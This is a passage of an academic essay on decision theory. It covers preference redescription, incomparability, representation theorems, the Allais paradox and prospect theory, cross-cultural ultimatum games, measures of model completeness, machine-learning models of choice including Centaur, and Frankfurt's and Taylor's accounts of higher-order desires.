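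People can also make this pattern of choices for reasons other than politeness. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a man in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon when the waiter offers him salmon or steak. The waiter then returns to say that there are also snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak, because a restaurant that serves such things probably has a cook who can be trusted with a steak. He switches because he has learned something from the menu, not because he is being polite or his tastes have changed. A third person might make the same choices for no reason.

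Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The examples of the guest and the diner support him. Their choices are equally inconsistent when considered alone, but we find them reasonable because we know about manners and restaurants.

### Which differences may count

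If some redescriptions are reasonable and others empty the theory of content, we need a way to tell them apart. The philosopher John Broome tried to provide one in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go to the mountains.

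His preferences seem circular, but they are not if "staying at home after turning down Rome" and "staying at home after turning down the mountains" are separate outcomes, with the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom. But anyone could defend circular preferences this way. Ana, who paid three euros to go from dinner to the concert to home and back to dinner, could say that staying at home instead of going to a concert is different from staying at home instead of going to dinner. Her preferences would then be transitive, though she would still be three euros poorer. If every redescription is allowed, transitivity rules out no pattern of choice, and a money pump cannot show that anyone is irrational.

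Broome responds by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If turning down the mountains is cowardly, and it is rational to mind this, then staying at home counts as two different outcomes for Maurice, and his preferences are rational. If turning them down is not cowardly, staying at home is a single outcome and his preferences are irrational.

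This rule gives transitivity some content again, but Broome accepts that it requires somebody to judge what it is rational to care about. That judgement can't come from a theory of instrumental rationality, which takes a person's ends as given. The rule also creates a problem for anyone who wants to infer preferences from choices. Completeness requires Maurice to rank the two ways of staying at home against each other, but none of his choices could reveal that ranking, because each option exists only when the other doesn't.

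Broome's rule suits the normative claim. An economist who only wants to describe Maurice can ignore whether the fear of seeming cowardly is rational and ask whether Maurice has it. The economist cannot answer this from these three preferences, since the fear is supposed to explain them, and needs other evidence, such as how Maurice behaves when someone dares him to swim in a cold lake.

### Options that a person cannot rank

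Redescribing the outcomes doesn't help when a person has no ranking of them. Completeness requires that, for any two options, Ana either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An argument that Joseph Raz used in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and that Ruth Chang has developed since, suggests that she will sometimes do neither.

Suppose Ana could become a lawyer or a professional clarinettist. She has thought about it for months and doesn't prefer either career. Then the law firm offers her €500 a year more. She prefers this to the original offer, because the job is the same and the pay is better. If she had been indifferent between law and music, they would have had the same utility, and the better legal offer would now have a higher utility than music. But she still has no preference between law and music, so she was not indifferent in the first place. Philosophers call this the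 small-improvement argument.

Chang answers the objection that Ana has a preference she hasn't discovered yet with a case that leaves little to discover. Someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea is the authority on which tastes better to her. She may find that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better than the first cup of tea but not better than the coffee. Broome prefers to say that it is indeterminate which option is better in cases like these. That is also a problem for the completeness axiom, which requires a definite answer.

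Raz thinks that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. She imagines a hopeless sculptor, plainly less creative than Mozart, who improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one tiny step could make him no longer comparable with Mozart, so she concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. This argument is not conclusive, because similar reasoning would show that adding grains of sand one at a time could never make a heap.

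Decision theorists can accommodate gaps in a person's ranking by replacing her single utility function with a set of them. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher value. For Ana, two functions are enough:

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Law with €500 more | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Music | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Both functions rank the better legal offer above the original one, but one ranks music above both legal offers and the other ranks it below both, so she has no preference between music and either legal offer. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences which satisfy suitable versions of the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but not completeness, can always be represented by a set of utility functions in this way.

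The set of utility functions describes Ana's preferences better than any single function could, but it doesn't determine what she will do when she has to choose. It also allows her to exchange the better legal offer for music, and then music for the original legal offer. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but together they cost her €500 a year. She can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an offer she has already given up. This policy is sensible, but it is an additional rule of choice that depends on her past as well as her options.

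Raz thinks that reasons often only make several options eligible, and that a person then simply wills one of them. If he is right, the model can represent the gap in Ana's ranking but not the act of will by which she closes it, and that act seems an important part of her agency.

### The same choices from different beliefs

Even if a theorist has described the outcomes sensibly and Ana's preferences satisfy every axiom, it is unclear how much the representation shows about her mind. Savage's theorem shows that, among probability functions, only one represents her preferences by expected utility. This does not establish that the function gives her degrees of belief. In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that quite different numbers fit the same preferences if the rule of choice is different too.

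Start with her probabilities P and define

b(s) = 9P(s) + 1.

An event she thinks impossible now gets 1, and one she is sure of gets 10. The numbers b are not probabilities, even on a scale that ends at 10. In the umbrella example, where the chance of rain was 30%, rain gets 3.7 and dry weather 7.3. These add up to 11, although it is certain that one or the other will occur. Now suppose that she ranks acts by

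V(f) = Σ b(s)·u(f(s)) − Σ u(f(s)).

Substituting the definition of b gives V(f) = 9 × Σ P(s)·u(f(s)), which is nine times the expected utility. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 and a V of 7.3 − 1 = 6.3. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.8 and a V of 0.8 × 11 − 1.6 = 7.2. V ranks all acts in the same order as expected utility, so we cannot tell from Ana's preferences whether she has probabilities and maximises expected utility or has the beliefs b and maximises V.

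In this example, b can fairly be treated as P on another scale, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. But Ana's beliefs could also be P², which would put rain at 0.09 and dry weather at 0.49, if her rule of choice took square roots before weighting the utilities. Any function that keeps events in the same order would work, with a matching rule of choice. So anyone who treats all these descriptions as notation for the same state of mind has to say that only the order is real. Zynda accepts this. For him, it can be a fact that Ana thinks dry weather more likely than rain, but not that she thinks it much more likely.

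Meacham and Weisberg object that Zynda's account of belief leaves out how much more confident people are in one claim than in another. Most people would immediately choose to bet that 2 + 2 = 4 rather than that George W. Bush is an alien, but they would take longer to choose between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. Zynda cannot give the natural explanation, which is that their confidence differs enormously in the first case and only slightly in the second.

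Their main, more general criticism is that being able to represent Ana as maximising expected utility doesn't show that she does. One can also represent a cash machine as a human bank teller who never gets tired. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, gets a blow to the head that gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he would love to see her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

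Many people will feel that someone who goes on protecting Adler can't really want to harm her. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this may be so, but that it is a further claim about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, and not part of the theorem. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that nothing in such theorems indicates that the probabilities they construct are a person's degrees of belief.

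Meacham and Weisberg then argue that the further claim fails whether it is empirical or a matter of definition. As an empirical claim, it conflicts with much of what we know about people. Many people who are sure that cockroaches are harmless would leave the room rather than brush one off their desk. Beliefs are connected to fear, anger, memory and perception as well as to preference, so it would be surprising if preferences alone determined them. If the claim is a definition, so that "belief" and "desire" mean the numbers from the theorem, then people who violate the axioms have no beliefs or desires. Those who do have them maximise expected utility by definition, so it is pointless to tell them that they ought to.

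The part about definitions is a serious problem for the constitutive claim, because experiments suggest that nearly all of us violate the axioms sometimes. A defender could say that being an agent only requires fitting the model approximately. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is trivially true if "approximately" is loose enough, and that if it is stricter, rival theories of choice approximate people better. They seem right about prediction, but a theory that predicts less well than its rivals can still give a better account of what choice is, so the defender still has a possible response.

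### Behaviourists and mentalists

Behaviourists about preference hold that utilities and probabilities are only a convenient summary of a person's choices, so Holmes could not have Moriarty's desires if he went on choosing exactly as before. Mentalists hold that these numbers describe, perhaps roughly, something real in the person's mind.

Behaviourism went out of fashion in psychology decades ago but remains influential in economics. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, its most uncompromising recent defenders, made "the case for mindless economics" in 2008. Dietrich and List (2016) report in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that Gul and Pesendorfer claim economists should test their theories only against choices, and that two theories which imply the same choices are the same theory. If so, the theory that gives Ana probabilities and expected utility is the same as the theory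 that gives her beliefs b and the rule V, written in a different way. A mentalist would say that at most one of them is true of her.

Dietrich and List object that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories concern how people lived. Physicists see only the trails that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, but few doubt that electrons exist. Even if choices were the only evidence economists could use, economics could still be about more than choices.

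Dietrich and List's positive argument is that scientists normally believe in whatever their best theories need, unless they have a reason to doubt the theories. The best theories of economic choice all contain something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs. So if economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally accept that people really have preferences and beliefs. Dietrich and List add that these need not be states that a neuroscientist could identify, because, as with Putnam's peg, a useful explanation can leave out the physical details.

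This is a good reason to think that something in Ana plays the role of belief, but it doesn't decide between P and b, since each plays that role when combined with its own rule. The argument also seems to apply to firms, since economists attribute preferences to them too. List could accept that, because he and Philip Pettit have argued elsewhere that some groups really are agents. People who find it absurd that a supermarket has desires will suspect that a state can play the role of a desire without being one.

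The polite guest is a better case for mentalism, because the rival explanations of her choices have different consequences. Dietrich and List discuss a version with a large, a medium-sized and a small apple. The guest takes the medium-sized one, but takes the small one if the large one has gone. She may have complicated preferences that depend on which other apples are there, she may be following a rule of politeness, or she may want her host to think well of her. All three explanations fit both choices. But suppose she later finds a last apple when she is alone and nobody would ever know who took it. If she only cares about her host's opinion, she will probably eat it, but if she thinks taking the last one is wrong, she may leave it. We could also ask her why she chose as she did. Dietrich and List recommend collecting both kinds of evidence.

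A behaviourist can accept the new choice as evidence and enlarge his summary to include it, but he cannot easily explain how anyone knew which new choice to look at. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski observe that economists rarely measure the payoffs they put into their models. They usually rely on judgement, sometimes by imagining themselves in the place of the people concerned, and so they use the everyday psychology that a behaviourist would have them do without. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, describe the aim of positive economic theory as prediction and understanding. A summary of past choices may be enough for some predictions, but it is hard to see how it could help us understand the guest if it doesn't include her reason for leaving the apple.

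Being able to fit a utility function to any behaviour therefore does not support the constitutive claim. If such a fit were enough to make something an agent, the twitching creature and a falling stone would both be agents. A defender of the claim has to limit the functions to those whose outcomes differ in ways that matter to the person. The defender must then know what matters to Maurice or the guest before writing down the model, and cannot learn this from the axioms.

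Some utility function will fit even strange, generous or self-destructive behaviour, so examples of such behaviour can't prove that human agency has features the models do not represent. To prove that, someone would have to show that two people could fit the same function, make all the same choices, and still differ in something that belongs to their agency, such as how they came to choose or what they took themselves to be doing.

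## How much of human choice the models predict

When a theorist fixes the outcomes in advance, expected utility theory makes predictions that can turn out false, so experimenters can test the weakest claim of exhaustiveness, that the model predicts everything people do. They have known since the 1950s that it doesn't. More recently, economists and psychologists have begun to measure how much it predicts, compared with the best any theory could do.

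### The Allais choices

Allais offered people two choices involving sums in French francs of the early 1950s, when 100 million francs was worth a little under $300,000.

- *A*: 100 million for certain.
- *B*: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

- *C*: an 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing.
- *D*: a 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing.

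Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk losing a guaranteed fortune. They also choose D over C because 10% and 11% seem nearly the same and the prize in D is five times larger.

No utility function over these sums of money fits both choices. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so let u(0) = 0. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100), and therefore 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500).

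If she prefers D to C, then

0.10·u(500) > 0.11·u(100),

which contradicts the first result. Making her more cautious or more greedy doesn't help, because the argument works for any values of u(100) and u(500).

Savage showed where the conflict comes from by imagining a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets. The table lists each ticket's prize in millions.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
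|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

In each choice, the last column is the same for both options, so independence requires a person to ignore it. Without that column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Savage himself initially preferred A and D. After setting out the tickets, he decided that his preference for D had been a mistake and switched to C. That is a reasonable defence of independence as a norm, but it isn't evidence that people obey it.

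The result also holds for smaller prizes. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people in Israel to make two choices involving hypothetical sums closer to a month's income. In the first, 82% preferred 2,400 pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The same algebra shows that anyone who made both majority choices violated expected utility theory.

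A defender of the models could treat getting nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 as a different and worse outcome than getting nothing otherwise, but would then need something like Broome's rule for deciding which differences between outcomes may count.

Kahneman and Tversky changed the rule of choice instead. In their *prospect theory*, which they revised in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory, people give each probability p a weight w(p) that can differ from p. A common formula is

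w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ),

where δ and γ are numbers that the theorist estimates from people's choices. If δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, then w(0.33) is about 0.412, w(0.34) is 0.418 and w(0.99) is 0.909. Certainty always has a weight of 1. Going from 33% to 34% therefore adds less than 0.01 to the weight of a prize, but going from 99% to certainty adds 0.09.

Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount. The first gamble gives her a 99% chance of at least 2,400, and within that a 33% chance of 2,500. Its value to her is

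0.412 × 2,500 + (0.909 − 0.412) × 2,400,

or about 2,220, so she takes the certain 2,400. In the second choice, the 33% chance of 2,500 is worth about 1,030 and the 34% chance of 2,400 about 1,000, so she takes the larger prize. These are the two majority choices. Prospect theory still describes a person by her options, beliefs, preferences and a rule of choice, so it is a rational-agent model in the broad sense, although its rule violates independence.

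### Selfishness and consistency

The people in Allais's experiment were inconsistent by the standard of expected utility theory, but their choices were not unselfish. Someone who refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game gives up money, though her preferences may be consistent.

Almost all the early players of this game were university students. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments that tested whether people elsewhere behave differently, in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers across twelve countries. The proposer had to divide a sum worth a day or two's wages. In most places neither player knew who the other was, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't seem to understand the rules. If both players cared only about their own money, and each knew this about the other, the proposer would offer the smallest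 possible amount.

This didn't happen in any of the societies. The average offer ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The average in industrial societies is usually about 44%. Refusal rates varied just as much.

| | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
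| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

A selfish proposer's fear that the other player would refuse a low offer can't fully explain the generous offers. No Tsimané or Aché player refused even a low offer, yet half the money was among the most common offers in both groups. Only the Hadza proposers came close to the offer that would have earned them the most on average, but Hadza players often refused low offers, which a selfish player would not do.

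Henrich and colleagues think the players treated the game like something familiar from daily life. Aché hunters often leave their kill at the edge of the camp for others to find and share out, and 94% of Aché proposers offered more than 40%. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. In their societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in a subordinate position and commits them to repay it when the giver chooses.

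Two features of a society's economy, how much people gain from working together and how much they trade in markets, accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers between groups. An individual's sex, age and wealth made no detectable difference. The 68% figure can't be very precise with so few societies, but the result suggests that a utility function estimated from students in Zurich would predict the Machiguenga's choices poorly.

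Like the experiments with students, these results refute the assumption of selfishness but don't show that anyone's preferences are inconsistent. One choice per person can't reveal an inconsistency, because a choice can only conflict with another choice. Henrich and colleagues say that economists need not abandon the rational-actor framework.

In a 2002 experiment, the economists James Andreoni and John Miller gave students several sums to divide with a stranger and varied how much it cost to give the stranger a dollar. Many students were generous, and some gave more when giving was cheaper. Nearly every student's choices fitted some fixed utility function over the two people's money. So generosity, which critics often present as a counterexample to the models, can be one of the easier things for them to represent, while expected utility theory can fail to fit choices that involve only one's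 own money.

### A measure of completeness

A single violation shows that a theory doesn't predict everything, but not how much it misses. The theory's percentage of correct predictions doesn't show that either, because some things are harder to predict than others. Predicting the direction of a share price correctly 55% of the time would be a remarkable success, but the same accuracy would be a failure for a theory of the Earth's motion.

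Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose comparing a model's errors with the errors of two other rules. One is a naive rule, such as guessing at random. The other is the best possible rule that uses the same information as the model. They define

completeness = (error of the naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error).

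A model scores 0% if it predicts no better than the naive rule and 100% if it predicts as well as possible with that information.

Suppose a friend tries to predict how Ana will spend each of 100 evenings, knowing only the day of the week and the weather. Guessing gives the wrong answer on 60 evenings, a model of her preferences on 40, and the best possible rule using those facts on 35. The model's completeness is (60 − 40)/(60 − 35), or 80%, although it is wrong on two evenings in five. Now suppose the friend also learns who has invited Ana out each evening, and the best rule using this information would be wrong on only 10. The model's predictions haven't changed, but its completeness falls to (60 − 40)/(60 − 10), or 40%. A completeness score therefore depends on which facts the predictor may use.

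The lowest achievable error is easy to estimate if many people have faced exactly the same choice. The researcher makes a lookup table that lists the average or most common answer to each choice problem. With enough data, no rule based only on the problem can predict more accurately.

### Lotteries, games and imaginary coins

For risky choice, Fudenberg and colleagues used 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. Each student had stated the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule predicted that people would value a lottery at its average payout, and its mean squared error was 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory had an error of 68.43 and the lookup table 65.58. The completeness of prospect theory was therefore

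(103.81 − 68.43)/(103.81 − 65.58),

which is about 92%. Hardly any improvement is possible for a theory that knows only the prizes and their probabilities.

But even the lookup table leaves almost two thirds of the naive rule's error, mostly because different students gave different answers to the same question. When the researchers sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the lowest achievable error fell to about 55. Prospect theory is thus nearly complete in predicting the average student's answers, but it is far from predicting everything that any one student says.

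The second application used more than 23,000 choices in two-player games with three options each. Here is one of the games, where the first payoff in each pair goes to the player who chooses a row.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 40, 40 | 10, 20 | 70, 30 |
| a₂ | 20, 10 | 80, 80 | 0, 100 |
| a₃ | 30, 70 | 100, 0 | 60, 60 |

In this game, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose a₁, since a player who switched to a₂ or a₃ would get 20 or 30 instead of 40. Equilibrium analysis often predicts poorly when people see a game for the first time. The *cognitive hierarchy* model assumes instead that players reason to different depths. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a random pick, which here is a₃, because its average payoff is 63, compared with 40 and 33 for the other rows. A level-2 player who expects a₃ chooses a₁, and so on.

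This model's completeness was 68% both in games where no option was worse than another whatever the opponent did and in games like the one above, where the players could get a much larger joint payoff by abandoning this kind of reasoning. It was 97% in games where the level-1 choice was clearly the best response to random play. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the model simply predicted the level-1 choice in every game. Many people thus seem to maximise their payoff, as the theory predicts, but with a very crude belief about their opponent.

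For the third application, people made up sequences of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, and the task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The best model assumed that people expect heads to follow tails too often. It reduced the error from 0.25 to 0.2492, while the lookup table reduced it to 0.2441, so the model's completeness was 14%. A rule that used only the number of heads so far could achieve 59%. These figures show that an established theory can miss most of the predictable pattern in the data, but they are not evidence against utility maximisation, because the models concern people's idea of randomness and not their preferences.

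### A good score for a flexible theory

A high completeness score is less impressive if the theory could have fitted almost any data, because its fit to the actual data is then little evidence that it is relevant to them (Fudenberg and Liang 2020). In the extreme case, a theory that allows every possible rule is always 100% complete but predicts nothing until someone supplies the data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore recommends reporting restrictiveness as well, which measures how badly a model fits invented patterns of behaviour, and a good theory should score high on both.

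A theory can also be tested on new data without being refitted. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, took each theory's parameter values from earlier studies and applied them to the Zurich lotteries. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted to the data, and expected utility theory kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory, kept 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from the fitting. Einsiedler also found that the formulas alone rule out little conceivable behaviour. Most of prospect theory's restrictions on behaviour come from economists having a good idea of its usual parameter values.

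This partly answers the worry that a utility function can fit any behaviour. A utility function alone may rule out almost nothing, but economists who use one have usually learned something about people from earlier experiments, and they can use that knowledge to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

### Letting a machine search for the theory

For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices between pairs of gambles for 9,831 problems, more than thirty times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They then used neural networks, which can approximate almost any mathematical function, to look for the best theory of each type. For expected utility theory, they kept the choice rule and had a network find the utility function that predicted best. For prospect theory,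 a network also found the probability weights. They then removed the assumptions one at a time, until the last network could use all the information about both gambles in any way.

Each theory's score was how often it correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose in problems not used to train it.

| Type of theory | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, best utility function | 81.41% |
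| Prospect theory, best utilities and weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.81% |

The largest improvement came from allowing the value of one gamble to depend on what the other gamble offered. The classical model's basic assumption that an agent has a single ranking of gambles rules out this dependence, so the improvement is evidence against that assumption. But the differences in the table are fairly small. If tossing a coin is the naive rule and the unrestricted network is the best possible one, the best version of expected utility theory has a completeness of (81.41 − 50)/(84.81 − 50), or about 90%. The true figure could be lower, since a better network might exist. Counting majorities also hides some of the differences, because a theory gets full credit for predicting that 51% of people will choose a gamble that 95% of them choose.

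On the Zurich lotteries, by contrast, Fudenberg and colleagues gave expected utility theory a completeness of only 11% in their 2019 version. That figure needs caution, because their stated formula omits the step that converts utility back into money, and the main results of the 2021 version don't include the figure. Much of the gap between 11% and 90% probably comes from the naive rule used for Zurich. It valued each lottery at its average payout, which is already a simple form of expected utility theory, so the full theory had much less room to improve on it than on a coin toss.

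Peterson and colleagues admit that their unrestricted network gives little insight into why people choose as they do. So they looked for problems where the classical theories did badly, and used them to design the mixture of theories in the table. It combines two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that depend on the problem. One utility function counts losses more heavily than equal gains, and one weighting exaggerates small probabilities. When one gamble is better than the other in every outcome, the model predicts that people will mistakenly choose the worse one at a small, fixed rate. The mixture predicted choices nearly as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data, and psychologists can read its assumptions.

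The same thing seems to be happening in game theory. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 games and found that a neural network predicted them more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt so far to predict human choices does not use a utility function. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of written records from 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. They held back some participants' records for testing. In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, they reported that Centaur predicted these people's choices better than specialised psychological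 models in almost every experiment. It also predicted well when they changed the story in which an experiment was set.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Critics accept much of its predictive success but doubt that this supports such a theory. In 2025 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that Centaur could reproduce a list of 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people manage about seven. Its match with human choices in the gambling experiments would not have led anyone to expect this. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls Centaur's performance remarkable but raises theoretical concerns about treating it as a candidate for a unified theory. The dispute is about whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a system works in something like the way people do.

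The critics are right about that step, because two mechanisms can give the same answers in every test so far and different answers in the next one, as the digits show. Defenders can reply that every scientific model fails somewhere, and that researchers can use Centaur to find patterns that existing theories miss, much as Peterson and colleagues used their network. But then the explanation will come from the theory that somebody builds afterwards.

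### Predicting without explaining

The lookup table shows most clearly that a model can predict well without explaining anything. For the Zurich lotteries, it is 100% complete by definition, but it contains only fifty averages. It doesn't show why students wanted less for one lottery than for another, and it can't predict their answer to a fifty-first. Prospect theory predicts the fifty answers slightly less well, but it connects them to a general pattern, that people give too much weight to small chances, so it also applies to lotteries that nobody in Zurich saw. This is still only the beginning of an explanation, because it leaves open why people weight chances that way.

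Expected utility theory gets the Allais choices wrong, so any reason it might give for them is not the real one. But a true account of someone's reasons can predict less than a statistical rule does, because it covers only part of what affects their choice. Suppose a network trained on thousands of ultimatum games could predict better than any anthropologist which eight of thirty Au players would turn down an offer. The anthropologist would still know that someone who refuses 60% of the money may be refusing to be in a stranger's debt, which the network's output might not show. She could also expect the same person to accept if convincingly assured that nobody would ever ask for anything in return.

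## Commitments, intentions and judgements on one's own desires

If two people always choose the same option and still differ as agents, a ranking of those options leaves something out. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes three addicts who seem to differ in this way, although they all take a drug whenever they can.

### Wanting to want

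A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as taking a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so he can understand them better. He may have no wish to take it, and may even make sure he can't. Frankfurt is more interested in what he calls a *second-order volition*, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

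Frankfurt's three addicts all have cravings they cannot resist. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and wants that desire to determine what he does. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires is strongest. He may want both to take the drug and to refrain, and may plan cleverly how to get it, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by the craving. Frankfurt thinks that animals and very young children are all wantons, and that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons.

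The wanton can be rational by the standards of decision theory, since his preferences can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A utility function might therefore describe everything important about his will, but the same function, applied to the unwilling addict, would not show that he is losing a struggle.

A modeller can reply that the addicts would make different choices from each other in other situations. For example, the unwilling addict would accept a free cure and the willing one would refuse it. In 1974 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed that a decision theory can include attitudes to one's own desires if it ranks all kinds of propositions, including those about one's own preferences. A smoker can then prefer smoking to abstaining but also prefer to have the opposite preference.

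A more detailed model comes from Gul and Pesendorfer, the defenders of "mindless economics". In 2001 they proposed that people rank menus, which are sets of options they will choose from later. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the options in A. Here u measures how good an option is when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. Choosing anything but the most tempting option has a cost, which is the difference between their values of v.

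Suppose that for the unwilling addict, abstaining has u = 10 and v = 0, while taking the drug has u = 2 and v = 12.

| Menu | Choice | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining only | Abstains | 10 |
| Drug only | Takes it | 14 − 12 = 2 |
| Both | Takes it | 14 − 12 = 2 |

He will take the drug if it is available, but he would pay beforehand to have it removed. If the drug's v were only 5, he would abstain even with the drug available, but the menu would be worth only 10 − 5 = 5 to him, because resisting is hard. Someone who maximises an ordinary utility function over the drug and abstaining would never pay just to have one of those options removed.

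Some people do risk money to commit themselves to a decision. The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later, and about 11% accepted.

The model therefore makes predictions that an ordinary utility function can't, but it doesn't show which side of the conflict the addict is on. The function u is only the ranking he acts on when he chooses menus in advance. Frankfurt makes the further claim that the unwilling addict *identifies* with his desire to abstain, and so can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will.

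In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson mentions a person with a puritan upbringing who now thinks sexual pleasure worthwhile but is still inhibited. If his inhibitions are strongest when he plans ahead, so that he avoids temptation, the model would represent the inhibitions by u and the pleasure he values by v. The same u and v would also fit a man who sincerely thinks such pleasure is wrong.

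Watson also doubts that Frankfurt's theory explains identification. A second-order desire is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases the number of "contenders". Someone could also be a wanton about his second-order desires. Frankfurt had already argued that a person can commit himself so decisively to one desire that no question about higher-order desires remains. Watson answers that this reply is either arbitrary or shows that what matters is commitment rather than the order of the desire.

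Watson relies instead on a person's *values*, the principles and ends he would defend, when calm and not deceiving himself, as making up a good life. A kleptomaniac's thefts are unfree because his desire to steal is independent of his values. Watson adds that people usually ask which action is most worth doing, and seldom which of their desires they want to be moved by. That seems right, and it means that adding preferences about preferences to a model, and then preferences about those, brings the modeller no closer to explaining what makes a desire someone's own.

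### Worthy and unworthy desires

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *Responsibility for Self* (1976) that we sort our desires into higher and lower kinds. This challenges the view that valuing something is only a calmer and more lasting way of wanting it. Taylor contrasts two ways of evaluating desires.

A *simple weigher* decides whether to have lunch now or to swim first. Both are good because he wants them, and he gives one up only because he can't have both at once. A *strong evaluator* judges some desires to be base, petty or unworthy, however strongly he feels them. If he is tempted to run from danger, he may refuse because it would be cowardly, even if he could run without giving up anything else he wants. With better timing, the weigher could have both lunch and a swim, but nobody can give in to cowardice and still be courageous, because resisting such impulses is part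 of courage.

Taylor's main example is a man who can't stop overeating. At first he sees this as a matter of dignity, and wants not to be someone whose appetites control him. Then somebody persuades him that it is only a matter of satisfaction, because too much cake raises his cholesterol and stops him enjoying other things, and that his sense of degradation is a leftover childhood fear. Taylor thinks that a man who accepts this has changed his desire as well as its description. He still wants to eat less cake, but no longer for the sake of self-respect. However, accepting an interpretation doesn't always make it true, because some interpretations are self-deceptive.

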